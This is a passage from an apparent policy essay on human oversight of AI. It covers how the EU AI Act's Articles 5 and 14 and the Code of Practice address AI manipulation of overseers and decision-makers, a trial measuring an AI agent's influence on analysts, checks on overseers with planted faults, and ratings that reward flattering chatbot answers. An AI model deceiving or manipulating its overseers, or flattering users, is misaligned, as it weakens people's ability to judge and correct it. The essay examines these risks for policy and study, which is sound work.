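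Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The harm may fall on someone other than the person manipulated, so the ban could cover a system that deceives an overseer. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

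Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and a year later to those built into regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Neither article covers the influence that the trial of Claude Code measured. Article 5 would probably not apply, because the agent argued honestly for defensible options. Article 14 requires that overseers can be aware of over-reliance, but the analysts could have understood automation bias and still chosen as they did. The article doesn't require anyone to measure over-reliance or consult an unexposed judge. It also concerns systems in use, and the Act largely exempts development before a system reaches the market, so in most cases neither article covers raters who train a model or managers who decide whether to release it.

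The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes somewhat further. It includes harmful manipulation, including that of high-stakes decision-makers, among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework that follows the code and includes this risk. But such assessments usually cover what a model could do to the public, so a developer could complete one without testing the model's effects on its own staff.

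### Deciding for other people

Most of the benefit and harm of brain stimulation falls on the patient who consents to it, which is why he may accept changes to his mind in return for movement, or refuse an on/off check. Others may suffer too. The manic Dutch patient ran up serious debts, and a caregiver interviewed by Thomson and colleagues said that life after the implant came with "its own set of drama".

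An overseer has no such right to accept the risk, because someone else bears it. If a radiologist's judgment has slipped, patients go undiagnosed, however content she is with the software. Respect for autonomy gives little reason to spare her from testing, or to let her keep a decision that she no longer makes well. It can therefore be acceptable to use safeguards on overseers that would be too intrusive for patients, such as routine checks with planted faults or a second judge who can overrule the first.

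Chatbot users can be judging for themselves and for other people at once. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up is judging her own conversation, and she may like flattery if she wishes. But if the developer trains on her rating, she also helps decide how the chatbot treats strangers, some of them more vulnerable than she is.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that writing about human oversight focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. Ji also thinks it matters whether that person can understand, question and reshape the decision. Letting that person appeal would serve oversight as well as fairness. A rejected loan applicant has not read the AI system's case for rejecting him, and he knows facts about his life that the loan officer does not. He is not impartial, but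 he has a strong reason to look for the mistake. Appeals miss errors in people's favour and harms that nobody can trace to a decision, and they come too late for a patient whose tumour has already spread.
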